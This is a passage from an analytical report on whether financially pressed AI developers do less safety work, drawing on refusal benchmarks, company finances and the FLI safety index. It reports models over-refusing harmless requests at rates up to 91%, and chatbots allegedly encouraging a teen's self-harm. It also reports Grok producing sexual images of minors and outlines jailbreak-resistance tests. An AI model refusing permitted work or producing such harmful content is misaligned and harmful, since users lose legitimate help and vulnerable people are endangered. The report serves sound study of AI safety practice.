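| B | 25 | 25 | 50% | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

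Models A and B have the same refusal rate, but A sorts the requests perfectly while B might as well toss a coin. Model C would have the best number in an advertisement, though it is no better than B at telling the two kinds of request apart. The last column is a measure called Youden's J, usually written as a number between −1 and 1:

*J* = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

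*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) uses this approach for biology. It is unrelated to Nous's test of the same name. It contains 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group share the same framing but differ in risk, so that differences in a model's answers reflect the danger of the request rather than its wording.

Applied Scientific's *RefusalBench* reports that nine of the models tested refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts. Those nine refused between 3% (Grok 4.20) and 91% (Kimi K2.6) of the harmless prompts. Kimi's *J*, the share of dangerous prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused, can therefore be no higher than 0.09, while Grok's is at least 0.92. This is good evidence that a developer can remove most needless refusals and keep the useful ones, at least for written requests about biology. It also supports the sellers' complaint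 that many popular models refuse too much.

It doesn't show that the sellers' own models do any better. If only 2% of requests were dangerous, a model with perfect judgement would refuse 2% of them, which is very close to Venice's figure. But if Claude refused 71% of Venice's test requests, the test must have consisted largely of sensitive ones. A model that answered nearly all of them either avoided needless refusals or was willing to help with serious harm, and probably some of both. To find out, a buyer would need separate refusal rates for harmless and dangerous requests.

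Nous's scoring has a similar problem because, outside the three reversed categories, every refusal lowers a model's score. If any of the other 29 categories covers weapons or hacking, a model can improve its score by helping with them. The main results for Hermes 4 cover mathematics, programming, knowledge, reading and writing, but don't include a test of whether it could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. A buyer can therefore see that the model refuses less without learning what harm it could do.

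### The sellers' arguments

The first argument is that adults should decide for themselves what to read and ask. Venice's chief operating officer told Dataconomy, "It's not Venice's job to parent the children of the world". The argument is persuasive for a sexual story about invented adults or an essay criticising a president, where a refusal protects hardly anyone. It is much weaker when the harm would fall on someone else, such as patients in a hospital under cyberattack. It also applies only if the user is an adult, so a service that relies on it has to check users' ages.

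Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang of Nous write that a language model can do very little by itself, and that people give it the power to act by building it into larger systems. They conclude that the builders of those systems should add the safeguards. A bank that uses a model to answer customers needs different rules from a publisher of crime novels, and each knows its needs better than the model's developer does. An open-weight model with few built-in refusals lets both write their own rules.

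This plan is weak because the person most likely to misuse a model won't add safeguards to it, and the developer can't add them once it has released the weights. Restrictions built into the model don't solve the problem, since users can remove those too, but they make it somewhat harder for a careless or unskilled user to get harmful help.

Sellers also argue that openness makes AI easier to study. Nous published the weights of Hermes 4 and the answers it gave in the tests, so other researchers can check the scores. Many larger companies publish less, and the material is useful to anyone who studies refusals. However, publishing the answers doesn't by itself make the model safer.

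Privacy is Venice's strongest argument, because a company that stores no conversations can't leak them or hand them to a government. But a service could delete every conversation and still use a model that refuses dangerous requests. It would be unable to review an account's history and notice that someone had asked for pieces of the same attack over several weeks. Venice told SiliconANGLE that it builds in some safeguards against illegal activity, and conceded that its lighter restrictions raise questions about misuse.

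### Platforms that can say no

A less restricted service still depends on other companies. An app store can remove its app, a payment company can stop handling its customers' cards, and a cloud provider can stop hosting its model. These companies can impose limits to protect their own reputations, even if the developer doesn't want them and the law doesn't require them. Such limits have appeared suddenly on adult sites. In June 2025 the subscription site Fansly banned photorealistic AI content, according to Asplund. The ban cut off creators who depended on the site, but they could still go to Fanvue, which benefited as a result.

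Venice relies less on outside companies than many start-ups do. According to Ludditus, Venice's mobile app is really a website that users can add to their phones, so it doesn't need an app store's approval. Besides selling ordinary subscriptions, Venice has a cryptocurrency that developers can use to reserve computing capacity. It also plans to buy its own chips instead of renting them. Whatever Venice's reasons, these steps give outside companies less power over what Venice sells.

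Venice offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which users reach anonymously, according to The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation*. Both companies set the terms for using their models, and either could end Venice's access. The anonymity makes it harder for the companies to deal with a single abusive customer, because they can't easily tell one Venice user from another.

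Platforms have less control over open-weight models because existing copies keep working. If a host deleted Hermes 4 from its site, the model would be harder for new users to get and a seller that earns money from hosting would lose income, but a determined attacker could still find a copy.

### Whether permissiveness pays

Venice is the best evidence that selling less restricted models can be profitable. The company had more than 3.5 million registered users by July 2026 and claimed to have become profitable in the first quarter of that year. It took its first outside investment that year, raising $65 million at a valuation of $1 billion. The Block put its annualised revenue at more than $70 million, or about $20 a year for each registered user. Many users probably pay nothing, and a smaller group probably pays much more.

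It is harder to tell how much of this money came from permissiveness. In 2024, Venice charged users to turn off its Safe Venice setting, according to Dataconomy, so at least some were paying for fewer restrictions. But customers also pay for privacy and for a choice of 200 models. On OpenRouter, people could use Venice Uncensored for free, which suggests it is difficult to charge for a low refusal rate alone. If one company can adapt an open model cheaply, its competitors can too, and they will soon push down the price.

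Nous had a similar problem, because it gave its models away. Shaughnessy claimed that people had downloaded Hermes 3 more than 50 million times, but those downloads brought in no money. The company's income now seems to come mainly from Hermes Agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's computer. By mid-September 2026 Nous had annual revenue of about $36 million and expected to pass $100 million by the end of the year, according to Cadena 3's *Nous Research alcanza una valoración de $1.5 mil millones* (2026). It had raised another $90 million and was preparing a version of the agent for businesses.

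Nous Research has also changed its sales pitch. Its product summary puts the agent first and doesn't mention censorship or refusals. Permissiveness may have helped Nous find its first users, but the company now has to win over businesses, which may care more about reliability and data security.

The founders' beliefs and the size of the market better explain why Venice and Nous became permissive. Neither did so because it was about to run out of money. Venice was profitable before it had any outside investors, and Nous promoted uncensored models before and after its large funding round. A cash-strapped developer could copy them in a few weeks for very little money, but it would enter a market where some products are already free.

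## Financial pressure at Stability AI, Character.AI, Z.ai and MiniMax

If a shortage of cash makes developers careless, a company should do less safety work as its money runs out and more once new money arrives. We can roughly check this against the histories of Stability AI, Character.AI, Z.ai and MiniMax because we know when each company's finances changed. Only Stability AI is known to have been unable to pay its bills, and it made its most disputed safety decisions before then.

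### Stable Diffusion in 2022

Stability AI became famous in August 2022 for Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into an image. It gave the model to just over a thousand researchers first and planned a public release within weeks. The model lacked the filters that stopped OpenAI's DALL-E 2 from making images of public figures or very toxic content, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022).

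Stability raised $101 million that October. PetaPixel's *Stability AI, Makers of Stable Diffusion, Could Be in Huge Trouble* (2024) puts its valuation after fundraising at $1 billion. The August release could help attract investors, so money may have played a part in it. But Emad Mostaque, the founder and chief executive, also believed in open models, and might have released this one in the same way even if the company had had plenty of money.

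Responsibility for the next widely used version, Stable Diffusion 1.5, is harder to establish. Another start-up, Runway, published it in October 2022 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, which then received a request to take it down. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public discussion on the site, one user called Runway's version a "pirated copy", and another wrote that Mostaque had announced on the chat service Discord that the request had been reversed. These posts show there was a dispute but are poor evidence of who had the right to release the model.

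IEEE Spectrum reports that Runway created Stable Diffusion 1.5, while Stability paid for the computing power to produce the training data and train the model. Stanford researchers later found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in the data. Stability says that it neither released nor maintained that version, but this doesn't address the training it had paid for. Whoever was responsible, the failure to check the data came well before the first reports that Stability was short of cash.

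Stability released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, barely three months after introducing the model, according to *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022). It filtered explicit images out of the training data much more strictly than before. This kind of filter is harder for users to undo than one that checks finished pictures, because anyone running an open-weight model can delete the checking program, but they have to train the model further to teach it content missing from its training data.

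Many users disliked the new version, and not only because of the filter. Stability had also replaced the text encoder, the component that converts a user's words into numbers that guide the image, so prompts written for the old version could give different results. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* describes this as the most important change.

In December, Stability released version 2.1 with a looser filter. It had raised $101 million two months earlier, so a lack of cash is an unlikely reason for the change. Complaints about version 2.0 are a better explanation. Stability couldn't easily ignore them because its models were open-weight, and anyone who disliked version 2.0 could keep using 1.5. A very strict filter also removes harmless pictures of people, so loosening it wasn't purely a cut in safety.

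### Stability runs out of money

In July 2023, Forbes reported that Stability was struggling to pay its wages and payroll taxes, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). By October, an internal forecast put the year's costs at $153 million and its revenue at $11 million, with less than $4 million left in cash, according to The Decoder's account of a later Forbes article. At the forecast's average burn of about $11.8 million a month, the cash would have lasted about ten days.

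Other figures are less extreme. PetaPixel cites a Bloomberg estimate that Stability was spending $8 million a month, and a since-deleted post in which Mostaque said the company was on course to take in $3 million that November. Together they imply a net burn of $5 million a month, at which $4 million would still have lasted less than a month.

Stability kept going partly by not paying its suppliers. Its October forecast showed that it had underpaid Amazon's cloud service by $1 million for July and did not plan to pay the $7 million it owed for August at the end of October, according to Data Center Dynamics. It also owed $1 million to Google's cloud service and $600,000 to CoreWeave, another cloud company. Those debts total $9.6 million, more than twice its cash, excluding Amazon's bills for September and October. A struggling developer can therefore sometimes put off its computing bills for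 a few months instead of paying them first, though Amazon reportedly threatened to shut off Stability's servers.

Stability would have gained little time by cutting safety work. Its forecast costs were $99 million for computing and $54 million for staff. A basic safety programme, at the $3 million a year assumed earlier, would have been about 2% of the total, and cancelling it for a year would have paid for about eight days of operation. A company in this much trouble has to cut its computing bill, find an investor or sell itself.

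Stability may still have lost safety work without deciding to cut it, because the people who understood its models were leaving. The Decoder reports that the core team behind Stable Diffusion resigned in frustration. SiliconANGLE lists former chief researcher David Ha and head of audio Ed Newton-Rex among those who left. Newton-Rex reportedly quit in protest at the company's use of copyrighted data, so not every departure was about money.

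In November 2023, soon after Intel had invested in Stability, the company was looking for a buyer and investors were pressing its chief executive, Mostaque, to resign (Bergen and Metz, 2023, *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers*). Two of the main investors, Coatue and Lightspeed, gave up their board seats. Mostaque resigned in March 2024, and the chief operating officer and chief technology officer took over temporarily (Fortune, 2024). In June, a group of investors including Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, put in new money, and Stability appointed Prem Akkaraju as chief executive.

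The evidence for the shortage is good, but nearly all of it comes from Forbes and Bloomberg, and other outlets repeat what they found. The forecast is the strongest evidence, because Stability's managers wrote it for their own use and had no reason to make the company look poorer than it was. We can't tell from it whether anyone cancelled a safety test. To find out, we would need to know how many people worked on safety, and which tests they ran, in 2022, in late 2023 and after the rescue.

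### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had developed, according to Quartz. That year he and Daniel De Freitas, another former Google engineer, founded Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play real or fictional people. Google was rich and had a reputation to protect, and Shazeer disagreed with its decision to hold the chatbot back. Financial distress at Character.AI can't explain his decision to start a company that would release one, because he made it before the company existed.

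Character.AI had raised about $150 million by August 2024, and its last known valuation was around $1 billion. It needed computing power both to train its own language models and to answer its users' messages. As a private company, it didn't have to publish its accounts, so we can't tell how close it was to running out of money that summer.

On 2 August 2024 Character.AI announced that Google would license its language-model technology and that both founders would return to Google. The licence was non-exclusive, so Character.AI could also sell the technology to others, according to *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* (Cai, 2024). Fortune (2026) puts the deal at $2.7 billion, 18 times what the company had raised. According to Quartz, people at Google told the Wall Street Journal that co-founder Noam Shazeer's return was the largest factor in the price.

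The agreement brought in money and removed the founders at the same time, so the money's effect on safety is hard to isolate. A company might become more careful because it can afford to, or because the people who wanted to move fastest have left. We also can't tell from the price how much Character.AI kept and how much its shareholders received.

Two months later, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that Character.AI's product had contributed to the death of her 14-year-old son. He had died by suicide that February after long conversations with one of the chatbots. More families sued, from states including Colorado, Texas and New York. One family alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and had suggested that killing parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

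The boy in Florida died six months before the Google agreement, while Character.AI still depended on venture funding. This is consistent with the company neglecting safety to save money or grow faster, but also with simpler explanations. The company had built a product for long, emotional conversations, many teenagers liked it, and its managers may not have foreseen what could happen.

Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, four months after Google's payment and two months after the Florida lawsuit, so either could have prompted the change. In November 2025, 15 months after the payment, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. If a lack of cash had been the only obstacle, the company could have done this much sooner, so lawsuits and public criticism are the more likely cause.

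Still, money may have made the second step easier. A ban on minors costs little to carry out but loses users, which can make it harder for a start-up to raise money. After the Google money arrived, Character.AI had less need to impress new investors.

In January 2026, Google and Character.AI were settling the families' lawsuits, according to Fortune. A settlement avoids a trial, so the allegations remain unproven. The families' lawyers argued that Google was also responsible, and Google has far more money than Character.AI, which had raised $150 million. When a rich company buys into a poor one, victims may gain a defendant that can pay damages, which partly offsets the judgment-proof problem.

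### Z.ai and MiniMax before their listings

Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both are unprofitable and went public unusually early, because tensions between China and the United States had reduced venture funding, according to a commentary on Stockopedia. To list, they had to publish financial details that most start-ups keep private.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, lists its shares under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. Its research spending rose from 84 million yuan in 2022 to 2.2 billion in 2024, according to an unofficial translation of its prospectus posted by saranormous. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* puts the 2025 figure at 3.18 billion yuan (about $455 million), more than four times that year's revenue. MiniMax reports lower research spending in its draft listing document, at $189 million in 2024 and $180 million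 in the first nine months of 2025.

Each company's runway in the table is calculated from these documents, Stockopedia's figure of 327 million yuan a month for Z.ai's cash burn, and the year-end cash in Stockopedia's *100 — MiniMax Balance Sheet*.

| | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the figures before listing | End of December 2025 | End of September 2025 |
| Cash and short-term investments | 2.75 billion yuan | $1.01 billion |
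| Unused bank credit | 5.24 billion yuan | $39 million |
| Expected monthly burn | 327 million yuan | $27.9 million |
| Runway before listing, own money only | 8 months | 36 months |
| Runway before listing, with bank credit | 24 months | 37 months |
| Runway after listing, own money only | 22 months | More than 34 months |

The last figure for MiniMax is the $960 million it held at the end of 2025 divided by the same monthly burn. This excludes what the company raised in the listing, so the true runway was longer.

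MiniMax was never close to being cash-strapped in this period, but Z.ai's position was less clear. Z.ai's cash, minus its bank loans, gave it a runway of just over six months at the end of 2025. Its borrowing had grown from 137 million to 690 million yuan during the year, and what it owed suppliers and others had more than doubled. But banks had also offered it 5.24 billion yuan in credit that it hadn't used, and its directors counted on this credit when they judged that the company could operate for another year. Z.ai was short of its own money but probably wasn't cash-strapped, unless the banks could withdraw the credit when it was needed.

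Both balance sheets look much worse than this because they count investors' preferred shares as debts. Z.ai reported net liabilities of 8.1 billion yuan, but it owed 10.1 billion to investors whose claims became ordinary shares when it listed. MiniMax's $1.3 billion of net liabilities had the same cause, and neither company had to pay these sums in cash.

### After the money arrived

Z.ai's financial position changed quickly. Its listing on 8 January raised about 4.5 billion yuan before costs. In June the company announced plans to raise another 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). In July it set out to sell about $4 billion of new shares in Hong Kong, The Standard (2026) reported. Raising the full $4 billion would cover almost seven years of cash burn at the earlier rate, though Z.ai plans to spend more.

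Z.ai went from having eight months of its own cash to several years' worth within months, which makes it a good test of whether money improves safety. If a shortage of cash had been limiting Z.ai's safety work, the company should have published more safety tests with the models it released from the spring of 2026. Its accounts report research spending as a single total, so they don't show how much went to safety. In the review of the year in its annual results, the company told investors about model rankings, prices, customers and chips, but not about safety tests.

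Z.ai also remained under some pressure after its listing. According to its annual results, demand had exceeded its supply of computing power since February 2026, even after it raised prices. A chip running a safety test can't serve a paying customer at the same time, so a boom raises the cost of testing, as it raised the cost of safety training in the mines. Z.ai could therefore be reluctant to use its chips for testing even if it had enough cash to last for years.

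Z.ai's sales model also limits what safety work it can do. In 2025 it earned 74% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers or private clouds. This appeals to organisations that want to keep their data private, but it makes it harder for Z.ai to monitor how they use the models. More cash wouldn't make monitoring easier unless the company also changed what it sells.

MiniMax had enough cash to last three years, but its listing document doesn't name a safety team. The document lists about 300 researchers and engineers in groups for text, images, audio, computing infrastructure and product development. Safety specialists may work within these groups. If MiniMax had few of them, a shortage of cash can't be the reason. In the first nine months of 2025, it cut sales and marketing spending by 26% from a year earlier but increased research spending by 30%.

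MiniMax has reason to take safety seriously because its companion app, called Talkie abroad and Xingye in China, lets people talk to emotionally responsive characters, as Character.AI does. The app had about 20 million monthly users and brought in 35% of MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2025. More than half of the app's revenue came from advertising, which gives MiniMax an incentive to keep people in the app whether or not it is short of cash.

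MiniMax also has more to lose in court than a poor developer. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued it in September 2025, alleging that its video generator copied their characters. MiniMax denies this and estimates that it would owe at most $75 million in damages. That is about 7% of the cash, investments and bank credit it had that month, so it could pay and has a financial reason to prevent further claims. The same sum would have been at least 19 times Stability's cash in October 2023.

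MiniMax tells investors that flaws in AI models and inappropriate use of them are among its five most important risks, because they could damage its reputation and business. Z.ai's annual results list 12 risks, including competition, regulation and access to computing power, but not misuse. This is only weak evidence of what either company does about misuse, since lawyers usually help write such lists and Z.ai says its own is incomplete.

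### What four cases can show

Stability AI loosened a filter soon after a large investment, so developers sometimes loosen safeguards even when they aren't out of money. A few cases aren't enough to establish how often a shortage of money leads to less safety work, or how large the effect is. To estimate that, we would also need to know about firms that ran short of money and kept their safety staff.

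These four companies also aren't typical, because they attracted enough users or investors for journalists to write about them or for a stock exchange to publish their accounts. A start-up that dropped its safety tests and closed soon after would probably leave no public record. Companies with listing documents are an especially selective group, because a company can publish one only if it has a good chance of raising money.

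The timing of events is also weaker evidence than it looks. A developer may decide to release a model months before the public sees it, and managers can foresee a cash shortage long before newspapers report it. Stability might have worried about money in December 2022 even though it had plenty in the bank. Standards also changed, so a 2022 image generator and a 2026 language model would probably have different safeguards even if their developers had been equally rich.

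The most convincing evidence would be an internal message in which a manager cancels a safety test to save money, or budgets in which safety spending falls faster than other spending as cash runs down. Companies rarely publish either, so it is difficult to show that a cash shortage caused a particular safety cut. For the same reason, the lack of a documented example is only weak evidence against the theory that financial pressure leads companies to cut safety work.

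## Whether poorer developers do less safety work than richer ones

A comparison of many developers at the same date can show whether the poorer ones do less safety work. It can't show why managers dropped a test, and company histories rarely do. The broadest public comparison is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades nine developers. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other powerful technologies.

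### The July 2026 index

The institute chose developers mainly for the capability of their models, and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, test results, news reports and a survey sent to each company. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each of six areas, then averaged the six results.

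The table shows each company's grades beside its known finances. "Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside checks on them. "Current harms" covers a model's safety benchmark results, past incidents, privacy and military use.

| Developer | Money | Overall grade (score) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $131 billion on hand | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | Yes |
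| OpenAI | Raised $122 billion in March 2026 | C (2.28) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Belongs to Google | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | Large advertising business | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai | Eight months of its own cash at the end of 2025; listed in January 2026 | D− (0.88) | F | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Belongs to a large conglomerate | D− (0.87) | F | C− | No |
| xAI | Raised $20 billion, then merged with SpaceX | F (0.65) | D− | F | No |
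| DeepSeek | Hedge-fund parent | F (0.47) | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | Venture funding | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

Some press accounts rank the companies differently from the institute's scorecard. An agency report carried by NDTV puts DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but the scorecard puts Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth. One sentence in the full report gives OpenAI a C+, but the scorecard shows a C. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

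### Comparing rich and poor

The four developers with the highest grades are all extremely rich, as we would expect if having more money led developers to do more safety work. The six that have tens of billions of dollars or a giant parent company average 1.63, and the other three average 0.56. But scores within the rich group range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread nearly twice as large as the gap between those averages. Alibaba and xAI both scored below Z.ai, which half a year earlier had only enough of its own cash to last eight months.

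None of the nine developers was clearly short of cash when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Z.ai had listed its shares five months earlier, and Mistral had announced a €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025. DeepSeek's hedge-fund parent was funding it, according to The Information. The institute chose companies for their capability, so a cash-strapped start-up with a mediocre model would not have been included. The grades can therefore show whether very rich developers do better than moderately funded ones, but not how developers behave when they are about to run out of money.

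Nine companies are too few for any statistical method to separate the effect of money from the effects of country, open release and leadership. Comparing pairs of similar companies is more informative. Alibaba and Z.ai are both Chinese and both release open-weight models. Neither has published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Alibaba has older, profitable businesses to draw on, while Z.ai loses money. They received the same letter grade in five of the six areas, and their overall scores differ by 0.01.

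The comparison between Z.ai and Alibaba is the index's best evidence that money matters less than it seems to. But only Z.ai answered the survey, so Alibaba may do safety work that the experts never heard about.

Anthropic and xAI, by contrast, are both American, can both raise tens of billions of dollars and both sell access to models on their own servers, yet Anthropic scored two points higher. Money can't explain a gap that large between two rich companies. Their leaders' different aims are a simpler explanation.

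### Grades before and after new money

Readers can use earlier editions to follow the same companies as their finances changed. The July 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025).

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
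| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D | D− (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |

Z.ai's grade rose during the second half of 2025, when its cash was running down, and slipped after its listing brought in new money. If a shortage of money had been holding back its safety work, we would expect the reverse. However, five months is a short time to hire specialists and publish their results, and the institute added two indicators to the July 2026 edition, on incidents and on military use. DeepSeek's grade rose and fell in the same way without a stock market listing, so part of the movement probably reflects changes in the index or in how strictly the experts marked. Over the whole year, Z.ai and Meta each gained 0.26 points and Google DeepMind gained 0.25, though neither Meta nor Google DeepMind had been short of money.

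The only company whose score fell over the year was xAI, and it had become much richer in the meantime.

### xAI and Grok

The Future of Life Institute reports no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. xAI does test its Grok models for dangerous capabilities, but one reviewer found "gaping holes" in the work. The tests included no data on whether Grok could carry out AI research, and the testers made only a weak effort to draw out everything the model could do, which can make a capable model look harmless.

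xAI has published a safety framework, and reviewers found some of its thresholds useful. But the framework doesn't require xAI to take any action on a release when a threshold is crossed, and it names nobody with the authority to stop one. Meta's and OpenAI's frameworks have a milder form of the same weakness. For example, OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

xAI's failing grade for current harms rests on events as well as paperwork. Reviewers cited reports that Grok had generated sexual images of children on a large scale, and that people had used it to make fake nude pictures of others, including minors. Filters against this are among the cheaper kinds of safety work, and a company that has raised $20 billion could have paid for them many times over.

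Some former employees gave a similar account to The Verge in February 2026. They said that safety work at xAI had all but stopped, and one said that Musk regarded safety as a form of censorship. They spoke anonymously and may have had grievances against the company, but the institute's reviewers reached much the same view from public documents. If Musk does dislike restrictions, that would explain why such a rich company has so few.

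Part of the fall may only reflect that xAI didn't answer the institute's survey this time, which it had done for every earlier edition. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that when Reuters asked xAI about the December 2025 edition, it got the reply "Legacy media lies", apparently sent automatically. But xAI's Grok 4.20 did well in the biology test described earlier. It was one of nine models that refused nearly all the dangerous requests, and of those nine it refused the fewest harmless ones.

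### Poor practice or poor disclosure

Every company that answered the survey ranked above every company that didn't. No measure of wealth separates the higher-ranked of the nine companies from the lower-ranked as clearly. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers also provided evidence for others. Z.ai, for instance, said that it could roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, had rehearsed an emergency in the past year and kept government contacts for urgent warnings. Reviewers gave it some credit for this, though nobody outside the company has checked these claims.

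Companies with safety work to report are also more willing to answer the Future of Life Institute's questions, so a low grade may reflect both a lack of disclosure and a lack of safety work. The Institute concedes that it often can't tell the two apart. It has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it can't assess spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it.

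A larger count measures only disclosure. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for a published safety result specific to each of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

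The researchers found a qualifying safety test result for 31 of 857 releases, or 3.6%. Nine of these results (1.1% of all releases) were public by launch day, and the other 22 came out after people could already use the model. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, and the remaining 13 had some information that didn't qualify.

According to عرب 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report on the count, the researchers required a number or a substantive finding about harmful output, attempts to get round safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They didn't count a company's statement that it had trained its model to be safe. DeepSeek, for example, claims in a public document to run safety evaluations and adversarial tests, but that claim can't be matched to a result for any one model.

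The researchers also did not apply a result for a company's main model to its other sizes and versions, which makes the percentages hard to compare between companies. Suppose a large company releases a model in ten sizes and publishes tests of the biggest, while a start-up releases a single model and publishes its tests. The large company has published results for 10% of its releases and the start-up for 100%, although each has tested one model. A start-up could therefore get a higher percentage than Alibaba by releasing fewer models. SemiAnalysis itself warns against using the percentages to rank companies by safety.

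The total is more useful, because four of the nine companies are technology giants: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. Whatever the start-ups did, these rich companies have published safety results for very few of their models. If they made half of the 857 releases and published all 31 of the results, they disclosed results for only about 7% of their models. They probably made more than half, given how many versions they put out, and the figure would then be even lower.

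These developers may have run more tests and kept the results private. SemiAnalysis gave no matching figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports with some of their major models, but nobody has checked their smaller releases against the same rules, so we don't know how far above 3.6% their rate would be.

### How the models behave

Outsiders can test a model without its developer's cooperation, so the results don't depend on what the developer chooses to disclose. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports results from Holistic AI, a company that sells AI testing, which compared how often several models gave safe answers and withstood prompts designed to defeat their safeguards.

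| Model | Developer | Safe answers | Attacks withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Anthropic | Over 99% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax | Over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | Over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | DeepSeek | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3 VL 32B | Alibaba | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 81% | 42% |
| QwQ 32B | Alibaba | 87% | 32% |

The start-up MiniMax matched Anthropic at withstanding attacks, while one of Alibaba's models withstood the fewest of any model in the table. Moonshot, another start-up, did almost as badly. Start-ups appear near both ends of the table, so how much money a company has is a poor guide to how its model will behave. However, MiniMax had about three years of cash when it listed its shares, so its score isn't evidence about a developer in serious financial trouble.

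The models differ in age and size as well as developer. The two from Alibaba are fairly small, and Alibaba's larger models might do better. Holistic AI also has a commercial interest in showing that safety varies and that buyers need someone to measure it. A model may score high for safe answers partly because it refuses harmless requests, which these figures don't count against it.

The institute's grades for current harms, which depend more on behaviour than its other grades do, show a similar result. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C−, better than Meta and xAI. Reviewers marked Meta down partly over child safety, including a $375 million jury verdict against it. The Chinese companies fell behind in the areas that depend on published tests, frameworks and governance. A moderately funded company seems able to get a model's responses to harmful requests right, though these are only one part of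 safety.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026) reports on a tracker of how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The differences between models were large, and open-weight models did worst. This suggests that the low grades of open-weight developers aren't only due to missing documents. It is weaker evidence about the effect of money, because Alibaba, a rich company, also releases open-weight models.

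### Mistral and open release

Four of the five lowest places in the index belong to developers of open-weight models: Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, NDTV reported.

Mistral is right about some of the indicators. One measures whether a company stops customers from training away a model's safeguards. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can inspect the training examples and refuse them, but a company can't do that when customers train the model on their own computers. Watermarks, which help people recognise AI output, are also easier to enforce on a company's own service.

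Most of the evidence against Mistral would apply wherever its models ran. The company has published neither a safety framework nor a policy to protect employees who report dangers. Its models did badly on safety benchmarks, which testers can run on open and closed models alike. The Future of Life Institute says Mistral's leaders consistently play down, and sometimes dismiss, the risks of the most capable models. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, says his staff contacted Mistral many times about the survey and got no reply.

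Releasing a model's weights openly is a reason to test it more before launch, because the developer can't recall it afterwards. According to OpenAI's survey answers, before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, the company trained them to be as good as possible at dangerous biological and cyber tasks, then measured how much help they could give. This imitates what an attacker could do with a downloaded copy. OpenAI didn't do this for GPT-5.5, whose weights it keeps private, and relied instead on a version trained without the usual refusals.

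Such a test costs more than an ordinary one because the developer has to pay for extra training and for people who can judge the results. A company with modest funds that gives its model away to win users avoids the cost of monitoring, but it may struggle to afford the tests suited to an open model. Alibaba could easily afford these tests but still got an F for risk assessment.

### What the law asks for

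A developer's country is a better predictor than its wealth of whether it has published a safety framework. The five developers that have published one are all American or American-owned, and they include xAI. None of the three Chinese developers has, regardless of wealth.

The law is a likely reason. The institute notes that these five developers published or updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. China's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users and don't require developers to assess how dangerous a model's capabilities are, according to SemiAnalysis. The Indian Express reports a finding that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

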